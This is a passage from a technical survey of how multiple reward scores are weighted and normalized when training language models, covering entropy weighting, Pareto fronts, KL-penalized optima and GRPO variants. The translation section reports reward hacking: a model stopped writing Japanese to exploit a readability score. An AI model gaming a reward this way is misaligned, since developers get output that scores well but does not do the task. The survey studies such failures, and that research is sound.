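wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/τ) / (e^(−H₁/τ) + … + e^(−Hₙ/τ))

where Hₖ is the entropy of the rule's ratings and τ, set to 2, controls the strength of the penalty. If one rule has an entropy of 0.5 and another 1.5, the first gets about 1.65 times the weight of the second.

The researchers compared five ways of weighting the same ten scores on RewardBench's safety tasks:

| Weights | Accuracy |
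|---|---|
| One randomly chosen rule | 76.4% |
| Random | 84.2% |
| Equal | 85.5% |
| Network that picks weights per prompt, as in ArmoRM | 86.0% |
| Entropy penalty | 88.5% |

Per-prompt weights scored only half a point higher than equal weights, and random weights 1.3 points lower. With a different base model, random weights beat equal weights by 2.9 points. ENCORE came first with both base models. With the base model in the table, most of its lead over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where ENCORE scored 91.9% and equal weights scored 79.4%. It was at most 2 points ahead on the other four.

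Entropy is also an imperfect guide to reliability. A rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, although it can't tell any two answers apart. A yes-or-no rule that passed every preferred answer and failed every rejected one would have the highest possible entropy. The correlation held for these ten safety rules, but it may not hold for objectives such as brevity, where ratings should vary widely.

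### Importance and reliability in one number

A reliability weight reflects how well the judge assesses a quality, while an importance weight reflects how much the developer cares about it. A single weight can't express both, because a developer may care a great deal about a quality that the judge assesses badly.

A criterion's influence on the combined reward depends on both the developer's weight and how far apart the judge scores answers that meet the criterion and answers that don't. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain, Δ, as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. If its assigned weight is w, its effective weight is w·Δ. Suppose a judge's gain is 0.9 for correctness and 0.3 for clarity. With equal weights, correctness then counts three times as much as clarity. Gains vary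 a lot in practice. With Mistral-7B as the judge and answers scored by how strongly it favored "yes" over "no", the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, but this correction usually made the rankings worse. The share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that a hesitant judge's small gain also keeps its random errors small, and dividing by that gain magnifies them.

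Their own method leaves the gains unequal but caps how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers. It ranked answers better than the alternatives they tried and gave the best result on a writing benchmark when they used it as the reward for GRPO. But a developer who wants the chosen weights to apply exactly would still need to equalize the gains, which makes the rewards noisier.

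### An early test of separate scores

Williams tested directly whether separate scores train a better model than one overall score, and whether the combining function matters. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to prompts from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data.
2. GPT-3.5-Turbo picked the better answer on one principle at a time, such as factuality, empathy or conciseness, with an instruction to ignore how good the answers were in other respects.
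3. Williams trained a separate preference model on the choices for each principle.
4. A combining function turned the preference models' scores into one reward, and PPO trained the policy on it.

The baseline used a single preference model, trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices under broader principles from Anthropic's constitution for its own models. Williams ran the comparison on five policies, from GPT-2-medium to Llama-2-7B.

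Crowdworkers chatted with two versions of Llama-2-7B at once and chose the better reply at each turn. Over 4,238 ratings, they preferred the version trained on separate principles by a large margin. In a second comparison, with 4,281 ratings, the preference models for the separate principles used GPT-2-medium, which has about a twentieth of Llama-2-7B's parameters. The resulting policy did about as well as the baseline, whose preference model was full-sized, so narrow questions seem easier to learn than one broad question.

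GPT-4-Turbo also judged all five policies against their baselines. The policies trained on separate principles won at every size, but their advantage shrank as the models grew. Williams expects it to be smaller still for frontier models, which as of 2026 are much larger than any model in the experiment.

The combining functions predicted human preferences about equally well. When Williams used them to train GPT-2-medium, the differences between the resulting policies were indistinguishable from noise. The training result comes only from this policy, the smallest, and from GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, because the crowdworkers saw only policies trained with a weighted sum.

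### Why the functions may have looked alike

Correlated scores are one possible explanation. When one answer beats another on every score, the minimum, the product, the median and any sum with positive weights all prefer it. These functions can disagree only when the scores conflict. For two normally distributed scores with correlation ρ, the conflict rate, meaning the share of answer pairs on which the two objectives prefer different answers, is

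arccos(ρ) / π

Two uncorrelated scores rank 50% of response pairs in opposite orders. The share falls to 33% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 11% at 0.94, the correlation that Rao and Callison-Burch report between human ratings of correctness and helpfulness. Two functions for combining the scores will also agree on some of the pairs that the scores rank differently.

If most scores rise and fall together, moving weight from one to another changes few rankings. This could also explain why equal weights did as well as designed ones for Gunjal and colleagues and for Yuanbao Search, and why random weights did almost as well as equal ones in the ENCORE comparison.

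This probably explains only part of Williams's result. Some of the principles correlated fairly strongly, but others did not, and a dozen scores will rarely all agree on a pair of answers. The measurement itself may explain more. A win rate measures only overall preference, so a policy that became more concise and one that became more empathetic could win equally often. The experiment shows that the functions gave similar overall quality, but not whether the resulting models balanced the principles similarly. To find that out, Williams would have had to score the finished policies on each principle separately.

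The method of combining scores can matter a lot when it discards information. When Fan and colleagues turned their judge's graded scores into yes-or-no verdicts before adding them, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 31.4%. Many answers then tied, and a tie between a better and a worse answer counted as an error.

Before training, a developer can score a few hundred answers with two combining functions, or two sets of weights, and count the pairs of answers that they rank differently. If there are hardly any, switching from one to the other will have little effect, at least early in training.

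### What OpenAI discloses

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes training on fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (remaining open to correction). A language model generated realistic conversations, each designed to test one trait in one field, such as medicine or law, and each with its own criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mix.

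The model's average score on seven of the traits was 0.607 on new conversations, compared with 0.406 for a model trained with the same computing power on the standard mix alone. It scored higher on all seven traits and did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and benefit to users. In a control run, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits had improved results on seven of them. The gains therefore came from what the evaluator was asked to reward rather than from the conversations.

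The paper doesn't give the criteria weights or the formula that combines them. Because each conversation targets one trait, the balance between traits must depend partly on how many conversations each one gets, much as the share of helpfulness prompts acted as a weight for Bai and colleagues. The researchers varied the fields that the conversations covered but reported no runs with a different balance of traits, so their results don't show whether OpenAI could, for example, raise corrigibility without changing the other traits. As a side effect of the training, refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

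## Which balances a weighted sum can reach in theory

Even if every score perfectly measured the quality it is meant to measure, and training always found the policy with the highest reward, there might be balances a developer wants that no weights can produce. Lu and colleagues write that fixed weights "provably" miss parts of some Pareto fronts, while several other papers prove that weights can recover the whole front. These results seem to conflict, but they concern different sets of policies.

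### Pareto optimality and the sliding line

Let Jᵢ(π) be the average score of policy π on objective i, over all prompts and over the answers that the policy samples. In the standard definition, given for language models by Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, a policy π′ dominates a policy π if

Jᵢ(π′) ≥ Jᵢ(π) for every objective i, and Jᵢ(π′) > Jᵢ(π) for at least one

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other available policy dominates it. The Pareto front consists of the average scores of all such policies. A Pareto optimal policy can become dominated when more policies are made available.

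If all the weights are positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is Pareto optimal, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. A weight of zero removes this guarantee. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two options that score (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). If all the weight is on the first objective, the options tie, and training could settle on the worse one.

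The harder question is whether every Pareto optimal policy has weights that select it. With two objectives, each policy is a point on a graph, with J₁ on the horizontal axis and J₂ on the vertical axis. Policies with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope −w₁/w₂. Moving this line up and to the right raises the weighted sum, so the last reachable point it touches is the policy with the highest weighted sum. Changing the weights tilts the line, so it can touch a different point last.

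If the outer edge of the set bulges outward everywhere, each point on the front is the last one the line touches at some tilt. If the edge has a dent, the line stops at the sides of the dent and never at the points inside it. A front with a dent is called non-convex, and this is the case Lu and colleagues have in mind.

### A compromise that no weighting selects

For example, a model might have three possible answers to a somewhat risky request. Answer A helps fully, answer B gives partial help with some cautions, and answer C refuses.

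| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reward, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Reward, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Reward, weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.76** | **0.60** | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.44 | **0.60** | **0.76** | 0.20 |

No weighting makes B the best answer. Its reward is 0.5 for any weights that add up to one. A scores higher when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.375, and C scores higher when that weight is below 0.625, so at least one of them always scores higher than B.

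If the policy has to give the same answer every time, B is still Pareto optimal, because neither A nor C is better on both objectives. B then lies in a dent in the Pareto front. But a language model samples its answers, so it can give A half the time and C half the time. It then averages 0.6 on each objective, which is better than B on both. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) makes the same point with three actions that earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1).

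Mixing policies fills every dent in the set of reachable average scores. If a policy follows π for a share p of the time and π′ for the rest, its average scores lie on the straight line between theirs. This means the set contains the whole line between any two of its points, so it is convex. Qiu and colleagues prove that if policies may randomize, the set is a convex polytope (a shape with flat faces and corners) and every Pareto optimal policy can be found using positive weights. They also prove that weights can miss some Pareto optimal policies when randomizing isn't allowed. With K objectives, a mixture of at most K non-random policies can reach any point on the front, according to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

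### What each side assumes

Zhong and colleagues carry this argument over to language models. Their theorem states that training on all weightings recovers the entire Pareto front "for almost every preference", under two assumptions:

- For every choice of weights, training reaches the highest possible value of the combined objective.
- The model can represent every probability distribution over answers.

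The second assumption guarantees that any mixture of two policies is also a policy the model can learn. The proof then follows the steps above, with one small error. Zhong and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from every objective, which means a mixture can score higher than the average of its parts, but they state that it scores exactly the average. For example, if the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.11 for always answering A or always answering C, but only 0.04 for choosing between A and C with equal probability. The proof still holds because it only requires that a mixture never score below the average, which is true.

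Zhong and colleagues call both assumptions easy to satisfy. This seems optimistic, because all prompts share a real network's limited number of parameters, and the researchers trained only a small add-on to the network.

Lu and colleagues base their case on the mapping from a policy's parameters to the objectives, which they correctly call "highly non-linear and non-convex", but such a mapping does not by itself make the front curve inward. Suppose a network has one parameter θ and gives answer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and answer C otherwise. Each average score follows an S-shaped curve as θ changes, but when the scores are plotted against each other, they all lie on the straight line between A and C.

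A dent can occur only if the network can't produce some mixtures. For example, suppose a network makes two choices per answer, each independently bold with probability θ and cautious otherwise. Two bold choices produce A, two cautious ones produce C, and one of each produces B. At θ = 0.5, both average scores are 0.55, below the 0.6 that an equal mix of A and C would give. Raising θ always increases helpfulness and reduces harmlessness, so every value of θ is Pareto optimal for this network. But for every choice of weights, the weighted sum is highest at θ = 0 or θ = 1, so maximizing it never gives a balance in between.

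This particular limit doesn't apply to a language model, because each piece of text it writes depends on the pieces before it. Other limits could have the same effect. For example, a small network might be unable to learn to treat two kinds of prompts differently. Lu and colleagues cite a survey for their claim, but it concludes that weights are sufficient once policies may randomize, so it supports the claim only for policies that can't randomize. It is an empirical question whether the limits of a real language model create dents large enough to matter.

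The experiments don't settle whether the front has dents. Zhong and colleagues measured smooth, outward-bulging fronts for helpfulness and harmlessness, as their theorem predicts, but there could be a small dent between the measured points. Lu and colleagues report that changing the weights during training led to models that dominate those trained with fixed weights. A dent can't explain this result, because the policy with the highest weighted sum is Pareto optimal on a front of any shape. If another policy of the same network dominates the fixed-weight model, then either fixed-weight training didn't reach the highest weighted sum or the test problems differed from the training problems. The KL penalty can't explain the result for their gradient-based method either, since they left the penalty out of those experiments. Their results are better evidence against Zhong and colleagues' first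 assumption, that training reaches the maximum, than against the second.

### Balanced averages, unbalanced answers

A policy that alternates between A and C is balanced only on average. Half the users who make the risky request get full help, and the other half get a refusal. According to the 2014 survey, randomizing is sometimes unacceptable, for instance when a policy chooses a patient's treatment.

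A policy without any randomness can also average 0.6 on both objectives, by always helping with one risky request and always refusing a similar one. A developer who looks only at the averages over a test set can't distinguish this policy or the random one from a policy whose answers all score 0.6 on both.

If the developer wants B, the reward has to favor balance within each answer, as the minimum does in the table. The result depends on whether the developer applies the minimum to each answer's scores or to the average scores. Applied to each answer, the minimum is 0.2 for A and C and 0.5 for B, so it favors B. Applied to the averages, it is 0.6 for the mixture and 0.5 for B, so it favors the mixture. A weighted sum gives the same result either way, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

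This distinction also limits the Panacea theorem, which covers a second way of combining objectives, the Tchebycheff function. Under this function, training minimizes the largest weighted shortfall,

max over i of wᵢ · (zᵢ − Jᵢ(π))

where zᵢ is the highest value that objective i could reach. The theorem applies the function to the averages, as in this formula. But for reinforcement learning, Zhong and colleagues' training formula applies it to each answer's scores. In the example, with equal weights and both z values at 1, the first version selects the even mixture of A and C and the second selects B. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the second version.

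Qiu and colleagues recommend the version based on averages because it lets the developer use the weights to choose a point on the front. In the example, the front is the straight line from A to C. At equal weights, every point on this line has the same weighted sum, 0.6, so no mixture is better than another. If the weight on helpfulness is above 0.5, the best policy is to answer A every time. Each balance on the line is optimal for some weights, consistent with the theorems, but the developer can't use the weights in a weighted sum to choose between them. With the Tchebycheff function, the best share of A in this example equals the weight on helpfulness, so at a weight of 0.7 the best policy answers A 70% of the time.

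### The optimum under a KL penalty

Most training for general helpfulness includes a KL penalty, which makes the weighted sum respond more smoothly. With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula:

π_w(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model, the scores are for answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

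Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it in one step. For any policy π, the average reward minus the penalty equals

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_w)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second term is −β times the divergence between π and π_w, which is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. So π_w is the only optimum, and the ties from the previous example disappear.

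Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability and β is 0.1. At equal weights, the rewards are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, and the formula gives A and C 42% each and B 16%. Changing the weights to 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness raises A to 90% and lowers B to 7% and C to 4%. Average helpfulness rises from 0.58 to 0.94, and average harmlessness falls from 0.58 to 0.25.

How sharply the policy responds depends on β. The table shows the probability of answer A:

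| Weight on helpfulness | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 42% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 37% | 73% | almost 100% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 1.0 | 49% | 99% | almost 100% |

At β = 1, A makes up less than half of the answers even with all the weight on helpfulness. At β = 0.01, the weight acts as a switch, and moving it from 0.50 to 0.51 raises A's share from 50% to 83%. Only the middle setting gives the developer much of a usable range, and even there most of it lies between weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

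The weights and β enter the formula only as the ratios wᵢ/β. Doubling every weight therefore has the same effect as halving β, so readers can't tell which setting a developer used from the weights alone.

The penalty also lowers quality somewhat, because it keeps B in use. At equal weights, the policy averages 0.584 on both objectives, whereas an even mixture of A and C would average 0.6. The optimum lies on the Pareto front only if staying close to the starting model counts as part of every objective, as it does for Zhong and colleagues.

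The formula gives zero probability to any answer that the starting model would never write, and changing the weights has less effect on the probability of a rare answer. If the starting model gives B 98% of the time and A and C 1% each, the same change of weights at β = 0.1 raises A from 2.6% to 12%, instead of from 42% to 90%.

### What changing one weight does

The formula also shows how fast each average score changes with each weight. Take its logarithm:

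log π_w(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)/β − log Z(x)

If the weight on objective j rises slightly, the second term grows at the rate rⱼ/β. The last term grows at the rate E[rⱼ]/β, where E[rⱼ] is the policy's current average score on objective j for this prompt. An answer's log-probability therefore changes at the rate

(rⱼ − E[rⱼ]) / β

Answers that score above the policy's average on objective j become more likely, and the others become less likely. To get the effect on the average of another score rᵢ, multiply each answer's rᵢ by the change in its probability and add up the results:

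∂E[rᵢ] / ∂wⱼ = Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) / β

The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers that score high on one objective tend to score high on the other, negative if they tend to score low on it, and zero if there is no such tendency. For i = j, it is the variance of the score. Only differences between answers to the same prompt count, so even a strong correlation across the dataset has no effect if it arises because some prompts are easier than others.

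In the three-answer example at equal weights and β = 0.1, the variance of helpfulness is 0.136 and its covariance with harmlessness is −0.134. Increasing only the helpfulness weight by 0.01 therefore raises average helpfulness by about 0.014 and lowers average harmlessness by about 0.013. If the harmlessness weight also falls by 0.01, both effects roughly double, to 0.027.

Under the formula, a weight has little effect when the policy's answers to a prompt all get about the same score on that weight's objective, because the variance is then near zero. This can happen because the judge gives every answer the same rating or because the policy has settled on one kind of answer. In the example, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the effect of changing it further to about a quarter, because 90% of the answers are now A. Extrapolating from the effect at 0.5 would predict a rise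 in helpfulness of 0.54, but the rise is 0.35.

The same rule gives the side effects on any other property of an answer, including one that nobody scores, when that property takes the place of rᵢ. For example, if A has 300 words, B has 150 and C has 50, moving the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the average length from 171 to 281 words, although neither evaluator question mentions length. A weaker penalty has similar side effects. According to an identity in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), as 1/β increases, the average of any property changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the whole reward.

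These formulas give the effect of a small change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the total change in a property g between the starting model and the optimum:

E_w[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀( g, e^(R/β) ) / E₀[ e^(R/β) ]

Everything on the right refers to the starting model (marked 0), so a developer could in principle estimate side effects before training by sampling and scoring that model's answers. In practice, this works only if β is fairly large. At β = 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a reward of 0, so a few rare answers can determine the estimate.

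### How well the covariance predicts training

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, apply the covariance to a single small training step. An objective improves in that step if its score has a positive covariance with the whole reward, which for a weighted sum is

Cov(rᵢ, R) = w₁·Cov(rᵢ, r₁) + … + wₙ·Cov(rᵢ, rₙ)

An objective with a positive weight can still get worse if its scores have a negative covariance with those of objectives that have larger weights or more widely spread scores. The covariances change as the policy changes, so an objective may improve early in training and decline later under the same weights.

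Lu and Jiang tested the rule on small models trained on several objectives at once. On IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the reward on 42% of prompts, far more than the other objectives. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value, while instruction-following rose by 0.19. This fits the rule, but the decline is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs (0.03).

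The rule failed to predict larger declines. On mathematics problems, accuracy rose to 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, although its covariance was negative on almost no prompts. On news summaries, coverage of the source dropped from 0.24 to 0.05 as the summaries shrank to about four words or word pieces, even though only 2% of prompts had a negative covariance. Lu and Jiang attribute these failures to the rule describing one step at a time. The covariance is better suited to explaining why objectives conflict than to predicting the result of a long training run.

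### When more weight lowers the score

Raising one weight while the others stay fixed can never lower that weight's average score at the optimum, because a variance can't be negative. This holds for changes of any size, since Dymetman proves that log Z is a convex function of the weights whose slopes are the average scores (divided by β), and the slope of a convex function never decreases. In theory, then, a weighted sum passes the test of direction, at least for the evaluator's score.

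The guarantee disappears when the weights must add up to one, because raising one weight then lowers another. With two objectives, the effect on the first score is

( Var(r₁) − Cov(r₁, r₂) ) / β

This is negative if the two scores rise together and the second varies much more than the first. Suppose a judge scores two answers on clarity and correctness, and uses only a narrow part of the scale for clarity:

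| | Clarity | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Answer Y | 0.5 | 0.5 |

X is better on both counts. The starting model gives each answer half the time, and β is 0.1.

| Weight on clarity | Weight on correctness | Share of answer X | Average clarity | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.588 | 0.764 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 77% | 0.577 | 0.731 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 92% | 0.592 | 0.775 |

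Raising the weight on clarity from 0.5 to 0.9 while lowering the weight on correctness from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the answers less clear and less correct. X and Y differ by 0.3 in correctness but only 0.1 in clarity, so the change shrinks the reward gap between them from 0.20 to 0.12, and the KL penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point. If the weight on correctness instead stays at 0.5, as in the last row, both scores rise.

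Here, clarity falls after a developer raises its weight, even though the judge is not faulty and the objectives do not conflict. The developer might suspect either problem, but repeating the run with the other weight held fixed, or with a smaller β, would show the real cause.

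## How the training algorithm changes the weights

The previous formulas assume that training maximizes the weighted sum itself. But GRPO rescales the reward before updating the model, which affects how much each score counts. Two scores with the same weight can have very different influence, and in some groups of answers a weight has no effect.

### Weight times spread

For a group of answers to one prompt, the advantage of answer j is

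Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean(R)) / σ_R

where Rⱼ is the answer's reward and σ_R is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. When the reward is a weighted sum, this is the same as

Aⱼ = (w₁σ₁/σ_R)·z₁ⱼ + … + (wₙσₙ/σ_R)·zₙⱼ

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of score i within the group, and zᵢⱼ is the number of standard deviations by which answer j lies above or below the group's average on that score. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity. The number in front of each z is the score's effective weight in the update. Since σ_R is the same for every score, the effective weights within a group are proportional to wᵢσᵢ.

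Suppose a designer gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and brevity a weight of 0.2. The judge rates all the answers to a prompt as about equally correct, with a spread of 0.05, but their brevity scores have a spread of 0.5. Multiplying each weight by its score's spread gives 0.04 for correctness and 0.10 for brevity, so brevity has 2.5 times as much influence. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the effective weights are 0.37 for correctness and 0.93 for brevity. For correctness to have four times as much influence as brevity, its weight would have to be 40 times brevity's.

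Correlations complicate this. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that with equal weights, the correlation between score i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σᵢ · σ_R)

where Xᵢ is the sum of the score's covariances with the other scores. For uncorrelated scores this is just σᵢ/σ_R. The numerator is the score's covariance with the whole reward, so, as in Lu and Jiang's rule, it can be negative for a score that conflicts with the others.

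However, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that GRPO divides all the scores by the same number, so their relative weights stay as the designer set them. In the example, one point of correctness is still worth four points of brevity. Brevity dominates because the answers differ ten times as much in brevity as in correctness. This counts as a distortion if the designer meant the weights as shares of influence, but not if they meant them as an exchange rate between points.

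### When only one score varies

Dividing by σ_R can also remove a weight's effect, which is harder to defend. If every answer in a group has the same correctness score, their rewards differ only because of brevity. Then σ_R equals the weight on brevity times the spread of the brevity scores, and the weight cancels out of the formula. Weights of 0.2 and 0.001 produce the same advantages for this prompt. If, for many prompts, a model's answers are all right or all wrong, the model will therefore receive many full-sized updates from brevity, which was supposed to be a minor score.

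Girgis and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small simulation where an agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding lava. They tried nine weights on the lava penalty, from 0 to 1. When they applied GRPO to the weighted sum, a weight of just 0.01 brought lava visits close to the minimum. When they normalized the reward and the penalties separately before weighting them, lava visits fell more gradually as the weight rose. The cancellation would explain this, because only the penalties differ within a group of attempts that all reach the goal or all miss it.

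The same researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan driving routes. When they raised the weight on staying within the drivable area from 0.25 to 0.8 and lowered the other weights, compliance rose from 62.5% to 64.3% with the weighted sum and from 66.1% to 76.5% with separate normalization. The change in weights had a larger effect with separate normalization. But compliance was 78.9% before reinforcement learning, so all four runs reduced it.

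### A translator that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They added two scores with equal weights: BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and jReadability, which measures how easy a Japanese text is to read. Across test translations from the Llama model, readability scores had a spread of 0.16 to 0.23, depending on the type of text, while quality scores had a spread of 0.05 to 0.09. Readability also varied more than quality during training.

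With GRPO, the Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. Asked to translate a sentence about technology and working from home, it wrote a simpler English sentence that left out working from home and scored 0.99 for readability.

The researchers' remedy, MO-GRPO, normalizes each score separately within the group and then adds the results. GPT-4o mini, which played no part in the training, compared the trained models' translations with those of the starting model:

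| Llama model | Translation quality | Readability | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by σ_R | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The other two models also lost some translation quality under GRPO, but their win rates rose to 53% and 66%. Under MO-GRPO, their win rates rose to 89% and 77%.

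The readability score could also be exploited, so spread was only part of the problem. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 69% of the Llama model's outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 15% before training and 6% after MO-GRPO. When the researchers added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, the share under GRPO fell to 1.2%, and GRPO's win rate was 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Even with no penalty, GRPO made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's Japanese translations more readable without lowering their quality.

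Giving conflicting scores equal influence can also leave a model almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a score for staying close to a reference length. After training with MO-GRPO, Qwen's reward-model score had fallen from 5.55 to 5.51 and its length score had risen from 0.42 to 0.44. They consider this the right outcome for two conflicting scores, but a designer who wanted training to improve the model might disagree.

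### Different scores, same advantage

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with dividing by the group's spread. In its example, each of two answers is scored on two yes-or-no questions and earns one point per pass.

| Points earned by the two answers | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by σ_R | Each score normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
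| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1 and 1 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

Under GRPO, an answer that wins on both questions gets the same advantage as one that wins on only one. Normalizing each question's scores separately distinguishes these cases, but it doesn't distinguish all cases. Liu and colleagues also describe three answers, where the first two pass only one question and the third passes only the other. They write that separate normalization would give these answers non-zero advantages, but with equal weights each answer's two normalized scores cancel exactly, so the advantages are zero.

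Their method, GDPO, normalizes each score within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the sums across the whole training batch. They tested it on tool calling, in which a model has to pick the right software function and fill in its arguments. A format score was 0 or 1, and a correctness score ran from −3 to 3. The table gives averages over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

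| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by σ_R | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO was 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

Lost distinctions alone don't explain the third row. Without the division by σ_R, winning on both questions earns a larger advantage than winning on one, yet the model never learned the format. A likely reason is that the two scores have different scales. Without the division, a group whose answers differ only in format gets a small update, while a group whose answers differ in correctness can get one several times as large. Dividing by σ_R makes the two updates the same size. So the division, which cancels a weight when only one score varies, may also be what allows a model to learn from a score on a small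 scale.

Other researchers' comparisons of GDPO with GRPO gave mixed results. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling experiment with a newer version of the test. On the smaller model, GDPO got the format right 97% of the time, compared with 81% for GRPO, and was about 2 points more accurate. But when Hu and colleagues trained four models to write code, the two methods' average results differed by at most 0.2 points on three models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead on the fourth.

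Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, got a much worse result for GDPO. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with scores for accuracy and length. Accuracy rose from 25.8% before training to 39.0% with GRPO on the weighted sum and 38.8% with separate normalization, but fell to 13.4% with GDPO. Since separate normalization alone did no harm, the cause was presumably GDPO's extra rescaling across the batch or their implementation of GDPO.

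### What separate normalization distorts

With separate normalization, the advantage is

Aⱼ = w₁z₁ⱼ + … + wₙzₙⱼ

Each effective weight now equals the weight that the designer set, as long as the score varies within the group. However, the exchange rate between scores is now distorted, because one point of score i is worth wᵢ/σᵢ. In the example with spreads of 0.05 and 0.5, one point of correctness is worth 40 points of brevity instead of the intended four. This rate also changes whenever the policy's answers become more or less varied.

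Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, prove that when all the spreads differ, a weighting keeps its exchange rate only if it puts all the weight on one objective. They conclude that each placement of the normalization step "preserves one object and distorts the other". They also trained a controller for a hybrid truck to balance six costs, such as fuel use and emissions. When they normalized each cost before weighting it, changing the weights had little effect on the controller's behavior. Girgis and colleagues found the opposite.

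The two results may differ because of the units. Rownak and colleagues had already used fixed properties of the truck to put the costs on a common scale, so amounts of different costs could be meaningfully compared. Points from an LLM judge usually can't be compared in this way. If a difference of 0.05 in correctness is serious but looks small because the judge uses only a narrow part of the scale, separate normalization corrects for that. If the difference is trivial, separate normalization magnifies it.

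Jiang and colleagues treat a large spread as useful information and a small one as noise. Their method multiplies each normalized score by its spread, which restores the ordinary weighted sum with a different divisor. It reached 42.2% accuracy on the mathematics tests, 3 points more than GRPO, with the same exchange rate between the scores. The divisor therefore affects the result even when it leaves the weights unchanged, because it sets how much each prompt counts.

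A large spread can also be mostly noise. In a simulated choice among 50 options, Ichihara and colleagues gave three scores the same underlying values and added random errors with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO followed the noisiest score and learned the other two slowly or not at all. A designer could roughly estimate an LLM judge's noise by having it score the same answers twice.

For yes-or-no questions, the spread depends entirely on how many answers pass. In a group of 16, separate normalization gives these advantages before weighting:

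| Answers that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

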